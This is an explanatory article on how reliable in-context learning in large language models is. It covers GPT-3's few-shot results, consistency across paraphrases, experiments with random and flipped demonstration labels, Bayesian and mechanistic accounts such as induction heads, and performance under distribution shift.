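# The reliability of in-context learning in large language models

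## What is in-context learning, and what would make it reliable?

In-context learning is a way of getting a large language model to do a task by putting instructions or worked examples in its input, without changing the model itself. The same model can label film reviews for one user and translate contracts for the next, with only the input text differing. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this a general method in 2020. How far people can rely on the answers depends on how they define reliability.

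Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, by training it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. To produce an answer, software uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The starting text is called the prompt. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

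### One prompt, worked through

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-line prompt for sorting film reviews that has all the usual parts. The first two lines, "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative" and "Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive", are demonstrations, meaning worked examples with their answers. The third line, "Input: Amazing. Sentiment:", has no label, and its review, "Amazing.", is the test input. The fixed wording around the reviews is the template.

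Nobody has built a sentiment classifier here. The model computes its usual distribution over the next token, and the user looks at just two entries in it:

$$p(\text{Positive}) = \frac{P(\text{“Positive”} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{“Positive”} \mid \text{prompt}) + P(\text{“Negative”} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

If the result is above one half, the label is Positive. The formula includes the whole prompt, so anything in the prompt that makes the word "Positive" more likely also affects the result, even if it is unrelated to the review.

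Now take the same two reviews and fine-tune on them instead. Fine-tuning treats the labels as targets and defines a loss over the weights $\theta$:

$$L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(\text{Negative} \mid \text{“Subpar acting.”}) - \log P_\theta(\text{Positive} \mid \text{“Beautiful film.”})$$

The training program repeatedly changes $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, then stores the new weights. The two reviews are no longer needed after that, because any effect they had is in the weights, and the model receives "Amazing." without them. With the prompt, $\theta$ doesn't change, so the demonstrations are included with every test input, and deleting them undoes their effect completely.

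Two examples are also far too few for ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses thousands or more. A network with millions or billions of weights can fit two labels in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with sentiment. Yet two examples in a prompt can be enough to get sensible labels.

### GPT-3 and its uneven results

Before 2020 the standard recipe was to pretrain a model once and then fine-tune it separately for each task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, set out to drop the second step. They trained GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and ran it on more than two dozen datasets without updating any of them. In the zero-shot condition the model received an instruction and no demonstrations. One-shot added a single demonstration. Few-shot used as many as would fit into a context window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. (Many-shot prompting,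 with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, had to wait for longer windows.)

Reliability was part of the motive for prompting. Labelled data is expensive, but Brown and colleagues also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset would learn accidental patterns in it and then do badly on other data. They argued that prompting carried less of this risk.

Here is a selection of their accuracies, in percent, beside the best earlier results that they list:

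| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| WiC (same word, same sense?) | – | – | 49.4 | 76.1 |
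| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| Un-reversing a word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

The prompted model beat systems that other teams had fine-tuned for TriviaQA. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance, and several rephrasings of the prompt did not help. Demonstrations raised its symbol-removal score eightfold but did not improve its score on reversed words. On LAMBADA, it scored lower with one demonstration than with none, though the zero-shot prompt also had a different format.

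With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Someone who had tested the prompt only on two-digit additions would not have known that accuracy dropped with longer numbers.

These scores also come from partly tuned prompts. Where a dataset had a separate development set, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best number on the test set. A bug had left some benchmark text in the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so they re-scored the model on the clean portions of the benchmarks, found little change on most datasets, and marked a few doubtful results with an asterisk.

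The individual failures are now dated. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 94% for GPT-4.1, which is no longer a new model, on a sample of GSM8K's school-level word problems. The warning that a good score on one task is little guide to the next has lasted better.

### Three kinds of model

The GPT-3 model that Brown and colleagues tested was a base model, one trained only to predict text. A base model given only a question may well continue with a second question, which helps explain why demonstrations mattered so much in 2020. Most models in use now have had more training. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a one-line request is usually enough for it. A reasoning model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), to write out a long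 chain of thought before its answer without being prompted to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a recipe that starts with fine-tuning on thousands of examples of conversational thinking, followed by reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on reasoning and other data, and a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Findings about demonstrations do not fully carry over between base and instruction-tuned models. For base models, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions in the demonstrations generally raised scores on mathematics problems from MATH-500. The model's developers left out demonstrations on harder problems, because demonstrations can constrain how long the model reasons. Among instruction-tuned models, the benefit seems to shrink as models get better. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025)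 tested everyday reasoning from generalisations and found that few-shot prompts raised scores by 29 points for Llama 2 Chat 7B and 25 for Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts made little difference to most of the strongest models, and Claude 3 Opus scored 7 points lower with them.

Demonstrations can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five of these models what should have been ideal demonstrations, high-quality reasoning traces chosen for their similarity to each test question. Accuracy fell every time. On the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The exam has only thirty problems, so a 6-point drop is about two problems, and all five models were fairly small (32 billion weights at most). But accuracy also dropped on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard reasoning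 questions, and the drop grew with more demonstrations. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) offers a possible reason: reasoning models write out much less of their working after a few-shot prompt than after a zero-shot one.

Demonstrations can hurt ordinary models as well as reasoning models. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning on absurd variants of real-world situations, few-shot prompts lowered the scores of nearly every model. One version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the puzzle, while Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) also points out that "zero-shot" means something very different for a model that writes a chain of thought without being prompted to. Results about prompting therefore need to be reported with the model and the year.

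### Four facets of reliability

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, call reliability a broad and vaguely defined term and split it into four facets drawn from an earlier survey of open problems in machine-learning safety. They wanted to find simple prompts that would make GPT-3 more reliable, whereas earlier work had mostly measured how reliable it already was.

The first requirement is generalisation, which means that the method still works under distribution shift, when the test inputs differ from the examples it learned from. The shift may be a new domain, small edits to the text, or the loss of a shortcut that worked on the original examples. Si and colleagues measure the drop in performance by the generalisation gap, the score on familiar data minus the score on shifted data. The gap must be read alongside the scores themselves, since a model that guesses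 at random on both datasets has a gap of zero.

A model shows social bias when its answers rely on stereotypes about groups of people. One of their tests compares the model's accuracy on sentences that fit stereotypes about who does which job with its accuracy on sentences that contradict them.

Confidence calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, four in five should be correct. A user with well-calibrated scores can accept the confident answers and have a person check the rest.

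Si and colleagues use "factuality" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean whether information in the prompt can override what a model memorised in pretraining, since that may be wrong or out of date. In one test, they take questions that the model already answers correctly, add a passage altered to support a different answer, and count how often the model gives the passage's answer instead. The altered passage is false, but it stands in for a fact that has changed since pretraining.

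Si and colleagues mainly tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which had been the most accurate model on most datasets in preliminary runs. They note that it is also called Codex or GPT-3.5, so the "GPT-3" in their title is a later relative of the 2020 model. They compared it with supervised baselines, which are models trained on labelled data for the task, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Most of these had between 110 million and 770 million weights. The original GPT-3 has over 200 times as many weights as the largest of those.

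The comparison changes both the method and the model, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about prompting itself. Si and colleagues leave open whether any advantage comes from the prompting, the training data, the training objective or the architecture. The comparison does answer a question a practitioner might have had in 2022, which was whether to prompt a huge model through an API or train a small one in-house. Si and colleagues also warn against treating the paper as evidence that GPT-3 is ready for deployment, and they list omissions such as malicious prompts and toxic output.

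### Right on average, or right on this input?

A fifth requirement is consistency. A reliable system $f$ should satisfy $f(x) = f(T(x))$ for any input $x$ and any change $T$ that preserves its meaning, such as a paraphrase or a different line break. People word the same request in different ways and cannot know which wording would have worked.

This failure may not show up in ordinary accuracy at all. Suppose two models each answer ten questions, with each question asked in five wordings. Model A answers eight questions correctly in every wording and the other two incorrectly in every wording. Model B answers every question correctly in four of the five wordings. Both score 80%. A user could in principle learn which questions to avoid with Model A, but that wouldn't work with Model B, which can fail on any of them.

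Faghih and colleagues have measures that separate the two. Let $Q_i$ be the set of wordings of question $i$, out of $N$ questions. Average accuracy is

$$A_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i} \mathbb{1}[q \text{ is correct}]$$

and the strict version counts a question only if every wording of it succeeds:

$$A_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{q \in Q_i} \mathbb{1}[q \text{ is correct}]$$

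Model A has a strict score of 80% and model B has zero. The strict score depends on how many wordings of each question the tester tries, so it means little without that number. For example, if the tester tries five wordings, a model with a 95% chance of answering each one correctly, independently of the others, has only a 77% chance of answering all five correctly.

Real models show the same pattern in milder form. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 of them on factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, but outcomes on individual questions changed much more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common falsehoods, Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original wording as by majority vote across the wordings, yet the two gave different outcomes for 23% of the questions. Some of these differences are less serious than a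 switch between right and wrong, because the grading treated declining to answer as a third category, so a change from a wrong answer to no answer also counted. Stronger models were more consistent. GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K was only 0.4 points lower by majority vote than on the original wording, though 15% of the questions had at least two different outcomes across their wordings.

Answers can also vary between runs of an identical prompt, because software often picks tokens partly at random. Faghih and colleagues switched this randomness off to isolate the effect of wording. *BrainBench* (2026) keeps the wording fixed, asks each question ten times, and reports the share of questions that a model gets right in all ten runs alongside its ordinary accuracy. A deployed system is usually subject to both kinds of variation at once.

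Which measure of reliability matters depends on the use. A company that sorts a million reviews to track a trend can rely on average accuracy, as long as the errors don't all go in the same direction. Average accuracy isn't enough for a patient who asks about a drug interaction, because the patient words the question one way and sees one answer. Consistency alone isn't enough either, because a model can be consistently wrong. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), more consistent models tended to be less accurate among the smaller models (a correlation of −0.51) but more accurate among the larger ones (0.79).

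## What does a model take from the examples in its prompt?

The two demonstrations in the film-review prompt contain four words of review text in total, which is too little to learn what makes a review positive. GPT-3 had probably learned this from the many reviews in its pretraining data, and the prompt only had to indicate that kind of text. Other tasks depend on rules that the model couldn't have learned in pretraining. If a firm sorts its post into "pile 1" and "pile 2" by a rule of its own, the model has to learn the rule from the demonstrations.

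Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two processes task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the inputs and labels show the model which familiar task it faces, and the answer then comes from pretraining. If that is all that happens, the prediction depends on which inputs $x_i$ and which labels $y_i$ appear in the prompt, but not on how they pair up:

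$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

If a user swaps the labels of the two film reviews, a model that only recognises tasks will still label "Amazing." as Positive. In task learning, the model picks up the pairing of reviews with labels, so the swap should change the answer. Task recognition helps when a user mislabels a demonstration by accident, but it fails when the user wants the model to follow an unusual rule.

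### Choosing between known tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical account of recognition. They suppose that a hidden concept shapes each document in the pretraining data. One concept might be the format of an online biography, which tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. It can make the same inference from a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and so complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

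The prediction is an average over all the tasks $t$ that the prompt might be an instance of, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(\text{answer} \mid t, \text{prompt}) \; p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

A pair of tasks from Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, makes a good worked example. The prompt pairs countries with cities, and the test input is the USA. Under task A the answer is the capital, and under task B it is the largest city. Say that A starts at 90% and B at 10%, since lists of capitals are more common. The demonstration "Turkey → Istanbul" fits B much better. It doesn't rule A out, because some people write that Istanbul is the capital, so let it be 4.5 times likelier under B than under A. Each demonstration of this kind multiplies the odds on B by 4.5:

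| Demonstrations | Odds of B to A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 10.1 | 91% |

If each task puts all its probability on its own answer, these are also the probabilities of "New York", so the model's top answer changes from Washington to New York at the second demonstration. A demonstration like "Japan → Tokyo" has a ratio of 1, because Tokyo is both the capital and the largest city, so any number of them would leave B at 10%.

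The starting probabilities matter most when there are few demonstrations. Suppose a different instruction at the top of the prompt lowers B's starting probability from 10% to 4%. After two demonstrations, B is at 46% and the top answer is Washington again. After five, B is at about 99% with either instruction. Tong and colleagues prove more generally that, for an idealised Bayesian predictor, the instruction's influence shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This holds even if the instruction is wrong, as long as the prompt doesn't attach a different wrong instruction to each demonstration.

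They also tested whether informative demonstrations help real models. The models had to name a sport for each country after seeing eight demonstrations. These either pinned down the rule (a distinctive national sport) or left several rules open, though both lists would look equally reasonable to a hurried user. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights was 56% accurate with the informative demonstrations and 16% with the ambiguous ones. For one with 235 billion weights, the figures were 60% and 20%.

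Xie and colleagues prove that the right task wins in the long run under certain conditions. In the average, each wrong task $\theta$ carries a weight proportional to $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio between $\theta$ and the right task $\theta^*$. (For task A above, $r_n$ is $-\ln 4.5$, or about −1.5.) The weight vanishes if $r_n$ stays below some negative number. A prompt is odd text, however. Biographies rarely go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps are improbable under every concept, including the right one. The proof therefore requires each demonstration to supply more evidence than these jumps can cancel out:

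$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and $\text{KL}_j$ measures how much the two tasks' predicted distributions for its $j$-th token differ. The terms on the right bound the error from the unusual start of each demonstration and from the separator between demonstrations. Longer demonstrations add terms only on the left, so the input text, as well as the labels, helps identify the task.

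The theorem also assumes that the model has fitted its pretraining data perfectly, that a simple statistical process (a hidden Markov model) generated those data, and that the right task was among the pretraining concepts. None of these assumptions holds exactly for models trained on real text. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts, and networks trained on it learned in context. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. The theory does not explain why larger networks did better than smaller ones that predicted the pretraining text equally well.

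### What happens when the labels are wrong

Changing the labels in the demonstrations is the obvious way to tell recognition from learning. The table shows what each process alone would do with the film reviews.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label for "Beautiful film." | Recognition alone: answer for "Amazing." | Learning alone: answer for "Amazing." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Positive | Positive |
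| Random | Either, by coin toss | Positive | A guess |
| Flipped | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Unrelated words | Foo | A guess | Foo |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They scored six models, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, by the probability of the label given the input (the direct method) and by the probability of the input given the label (the channel method). Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every case, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes caused larger drops. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them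 by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations work mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. For each of 17 datasets, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels and called the slope the sensitivity. In their own set-up it averaged 0.309, so switching from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 percentage points. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, for a hate-speech dataset. When one label is much more common than the other, as in such datasets, corrupting the labels also changes how often each one appears, and part of the effect came from this change rather than from the pairing of inputs with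 labels. Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt, and the average sensitivity was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for another.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Yoo and colleagues also got a nearly flat result when they used the channel method, a different score and only five datasets. They found that the tasks with low sensitivity were mostly ones the model could hardly do. Random labels can't do much harm to a model that is already guessing. Min and colleagues acknowledge that, with the direct method, several of their models were barely better than chance on many classification datasets.

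What a model takes from its examples depends partly on its size. Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels and abstract ones such as digits on 16 datasets, with models from three families. They randomly reassigned the digits to classes for every test input, because even "0" leans towards "negative" in ordinary text. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. GPT-3's smallest version, with 350 million weights, was already about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, extra demonstrations helped large models a lot but small ones only a little. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with digits as with the correct labels. Models improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

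Accuracy can also miss effects that show up in a model's probabilities. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on nine datasets and measured the probability each model gave the right label. Wherever a model could do the task with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered that probability, even when accuracy barely changed. LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model they tested, did worse with random labels on all nine datasets.

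They also devised a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Two of them collected private messages they had sent each other and asked models to identify the writer of each. A model may have learned in pretraining that people have writing styles, but not which style belongs to which of these two people. All but one of the models did better than chance. This is hard to explain without task learning, but Pan and colleagues raise a difficulty that no label experiment can settle. A model may have learned patterns like "similar messages have the same sender" in pretraining, in which case learning even a new pairing partly involves recognising an old pattern.

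### Flipped labels, and how far a prompt can overrule pretraining

Flipped labels contradict what a model learned in pretraining, whereas random labels only remove information. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels of sentiment and other two-class tasks, put 16 demonstrations of each class in the prompt, and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score close to 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it gave the reversed answer more than three-quarters of the time. Small models barely changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, as if the flipped labels had cancelled the associations learned in pretraining without replacing them with the reversed ones.

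Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models worse at following flipped labels. Measured against the original labels, the base models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, which shows they were following the flipped ones. The instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. When Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels instead, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. Tuning had made the models better at learning new pairings, but it had strengthened the old meanings of familiar words even more. Tuning doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, which can follow flipped labels, also belongs to an instruction-tuned family.

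Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that large models can override pretraining. In their tests, small models did respond to flipped labels, and large ones never fully adopted them. Accuracy on the flipped rule rose above chance, but predictions stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, even when demonstrations filled the whole context window. An instruction explaining the flip helped only at first. Much of the dispute is about what "override" means. Wei and colleagues count which label is most probable, and a model can favor the flipped label most of the time while still giving the old one substantial probability.

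The plateau is hard to reconcile with the simple Bayesian account. If each demonstration multiplied the odds on the flipped task by a constant factor, the old task would soon have almost no weight. Kossen and colleagues also found that demonstrations near the end of the prompt have more influence than earlier ones, although the order of independent examples should not affect an ideal learner.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and later results are mixed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses Navigate, a task in which the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "Yes" and "No" were reversed, prompting alone did very badly and fine-tuning did much better. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary prompting cannot overcome the built-in meanings of labels in small models. But *Understanding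 In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with just over a billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given context. Size alone evidently does not determine whether a model can learn flipped labels. How strongly pretraining ties a label to its usual meaning probably differs from task to task.

### Learning a rule with no text at all

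Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and some of the clearest evidence that they can learn rules in context comes from transformers trained only on numbers. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on sequences $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \ldots$, where $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and $w$ was chosen at random for each sequence. Because $w$ changed between sequences, a transformer could predict the next value well only by estimating $w$ from the pairs already in the sequence. The inputs had 20 dimensions, so 20 exact pairs were normally enough to determine $w$. As the number of pairs grew, the transformer's errors fell nearly as fast as those of least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a linear function.

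Whether this counts as learning or recognition is partly a matter of taste. The network had been trained only on linear functions, so it just had to identify which linear function produced the examples in each prompt.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, found that transformers held up better than a simpler type of network when the test data differed mildly from the training data, but both did badly when the difference was severe. Least squares avoids this problem because it solves for $w$ in the same way whatever inputs it receives. So the transformer had learned something that matches least squares only on familiar inputs.

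Tong and colleagues found a similar limit in a language model. They fine-tuned two of three versions of Llama 3.2 3B on six-digit additions, each in a different way, then prompted all three with additions of six to ten digits. The best-trained version was clearly ahead at six digits, but its lead shrank as the numbers got longer, until all three had similarly low accuracy.

Their theory expresses this as a bound on the error $\ell$ for an unseen prompt $z$:

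$$\ell(z) \le O\!\left(\kappa^{L^2}\right) \cdot \sup_{z' \in D_0} \ell(z')$$

The last factor is the model's worst error on the set $D_0$ of pretraining prompts. $\kappa > 1$ grows with the distance between the new prompt and the pretraining prompts, and $L$ measures how sharply the error can change between them. Ambiguous demonstrations make $L$ large because a small edit to the prompt can then change the apparent task.

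The bound combines the factors that contribute to failure in one formula, but it can't show that a real prompt is reliable. It is an exponential upper bound, so it may be far above the actual error. The proof also follows a straight line between two prompts, but there is no text halfway between "Turkey" and "Japan", so it is unclear how anyone would measure $L$.

### Induction heads and function vectors

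Researchers have also looked for recognition and learning inside the network. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the current token's hidden state. The last token's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token.

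An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. In the prompt "Dull plot → negative. Lovely songs → positive. Great cast →", the last token is an arrow.

1. The head matches this arrow with the earlier arrows in the prompt.
2. It puts most of its weight on the tokens that came right after them, "negative" and "positive".
3. It copies information about those tokens into the hidden state of the final arrow, which makes both words likelier to come next.

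After these steps, the model is ready to answer with one of the two labels, but the steps don't favour "positive", so something else must determine which label it gives.

A function vector, or task vector, is a summary of the demonstrations that researchers can move from one prompt to another. They run the model on prompts with demonstrations, record what certain attention heads add to the hidden state at the last token, and combine the recordings into one vector. Then they add this vector to the hidden state while the model processes a prompt without demonstrations. If this works, the model does the task as though the demonstrations were there.

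In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) connect these findings to Pan and colleagues' distinction. They gave every attention head a recognition score, which measures how much of its output points towards the set of possible labels, and a learning score, which measures how far that part of the output favours the correct label over the others. They switched off the top 3% of heads on each score, mainly in Llama 3 8B, on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt.

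Without its top recognition heads, the model gave one of the permitted labels only about 20% of the time, down from nearly 100%. Without its top learning heads, it still usually gave a permitted label, but accuracy fell by about 30 points. Most of the strongest induction heads also ranked high among the recognition heads, which fits the three steps above.

Part of this result is true by construction, because removing heads chosen for pushing hardest towards the labels will make the model produce fewer labels. The tests with altered prompts are stronger evidence. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no rule to learn, removing the learning heads made almost no difference, but removing the recognition heads still greatly reduced performance.

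They also built function vectors from each set of heads. On classification, vectors from the recognition heads raised zero-shot accuracy to the level of prompts with demonstrations, so the model had mostly lacked a clear indication of which labels to use. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, vectors from the learning heads worked better. Knowing the label set is of little use there, because open-ended writing has no short list of permitted answers. Most experiments on in-context learning use classification, so they may well overstate how much of in-context learning is recognition.

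Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked the two abilities through pretraining and found that they competed, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. The balance between them in a model may therefore depend on how its pretraining went as well as on its size.

### Where each account expects prompting to fail

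On the Bayesian account, a prompt fails when the intended task starts out improbable and the demonstrations fit a more common task just as well. The model then correctly answers a related question, for example by naming the capital of the United States, Washington, when the user wanted its largest city, New York. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help. The user needs examples where the two tasks have different answers, such as Turkey or Australia. If the task was never among the pretraining concepts, the theory doesn't guarantee that any prompt will work.

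If models mainly use examples to recognize a task they already know, familiar labels with unfamiliar meanings can cause errors. A bank that defines "high risk" more narrowly than usual may get answers based on the usual definition, however carefully it labels its demonstrations. Neutral labels such as A and B might help, since Kossen and colleagues found that models learned these faster than flipped labels. But neutral labels give no hint about the task, and small models need that hint.

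The work on linear functions and long additions implies that a model will sometimes fail even when the task is clear and every demonstration is correct, because whatever procedure it has learned works near its training data and becomes less reliable further away.

The experiments on attention heads suggest that the type of error can show what the model failed to take from the examples. If it gives an answer outside the permitted labels, it has probably not recognized the task, and listing the labels in the prompt may be enough to fix this. A model that chooses the wrong label from the permitted ones has recognized the task but not learned the rule, and listing the labels again won't correct that.

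## Do results on one dataset or task carry over to others?

People usually choose a prompt by testing it on data they already have, then use it on new data, which may be different text for the same task or a different task. Prompted models have done fairly well on new text for the same task, though the headline comparisons overstate how well. Their performance on new tasks is harder to judge, because it is hard to find a task that a large model was not trained on.

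### The same task on different data

Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 (the code-davinci-002 version) under three kinds of distribution shift. To test a change of domain, they used MRQA, a collection of datasets in which the model answers questions about a passage. Six of the datasets served as the familiar domains, and six others, with material such as school textbooks, served as the shifted ones. To test small edits, they used AdvGLUE, which rewords standard language tasks to provoke errors, and Contrast Sets, in which experts make a minimal edit that changes the right answer.

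The other two datasets, HANS and PAWS, test whether a model relies on word overlap. A fine-tuned model can do well on MNLI (judging whether the second sentence follows from the first) and QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) by checking how many words the two texts share. This shortcut fails on HANS and PAWS because the texts share nearly all their words even when the answer is no, as in "trains from Leeds to York" and "trains from York to Leeds".

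GPT-3 received 8 demonstrations for MRQA and 16 for the others, all from the familiar data. The RoBERTa models were fine-tuned on the full training sets. For MRQA, the table gives F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words; for the rest, it gives accuracy.

| Familiar → shifted data | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Gap | GPT-3, prompted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA, six datasets → six others | 81.6 → 62.1 | 19.5 | 79.8 → 77.2 | 2.6 |
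| GLUE → AdvGLUE | 91.7 → 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 → 69.3 | 14.9 |
| BoolQ → its Contrast Set | 86.1 → 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 → 80.0 | 5.5 |
| MNLI → HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 → 75.3 | 2.3 |
| QQP → PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 | 9.8 |

In all five comparisons, GPT-3 scored lower than RoBERTa on the original test data but lost less accuracy on the shifted data. It also scored higher on the shifted data in four of the five. The exception was HANS, where RoBERTa's accuracy fell five times as much as GPT-3's but was still higher, so RoBERTa would have been the better choice for data like HANS.

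On MRQA, Si and colleagues also tried demonstrations from each target dataset instead of the familiar ones, and the average F1 was again 77.2. The six scores they list for the familiar demonstrations actually average 77.9, which would put the demonstrations from the wrong domain slightly ahead. The differences were larger on individual datasets. On RACE, a set of exam questions, the familiar demonstrations were 3.6 points better. Si and colleagues suggest that demonstrations mainly tell the model what the task is, which fits the finding that random labels often do little harm. A user with no labelled examples from a new domain could therefore have used some from another domain, at least in 2022 and for this task. All twelve datasets test reading comprehension, so the result doesn't show whether demonstrations from a different task would work.

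The size of GPT-3's lead on MRQA also depends on the baseline. GPT-3 beat RoBERTa by 15 points on the shifted datasets, but its lead over T5, a larger model than RoBERTa, was under 6. Other researchers had adapted T5 using just one of the six familiar datasets. It scored 71.7 with prompt tuning, which trains a few input vectors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and 69.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. This seems to slightly favor leaving the weights unchanged, but the whole difference comes from one dataset, the textbook questions.

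### What a small gap can hide

MNLI has three possible answers and HANS has two. A model that guesses gets 33% on the first and 50% on the second, so a comparison of raw accuracies makes the shift look milder than it is. The usual correction is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. GPT-3 goes from 0.66 on MNLI to 0.51 on HANS, and RoBERTa from 0.84 to 0.54. GPT-3 still loses less, but its loss is now about half of RoBERTa's, where the raw gaps made it look like a fifth.

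HANS also has several kinds of sentence pair, and GPT-3's accuracy differed enormously between them. In each of the invented examples here, the second sentence does not follow from the first.

| What the sentences share | Example | Accuracy when it follows | Accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words, in any order | "The judge thanked the clerk." / "The clerk thanked the judge." | 87.9 | 96.9 |
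| An unbroken run of words | "The judge near the clerks slept." / "The clerks slept." | 84.0 | 53.7 |
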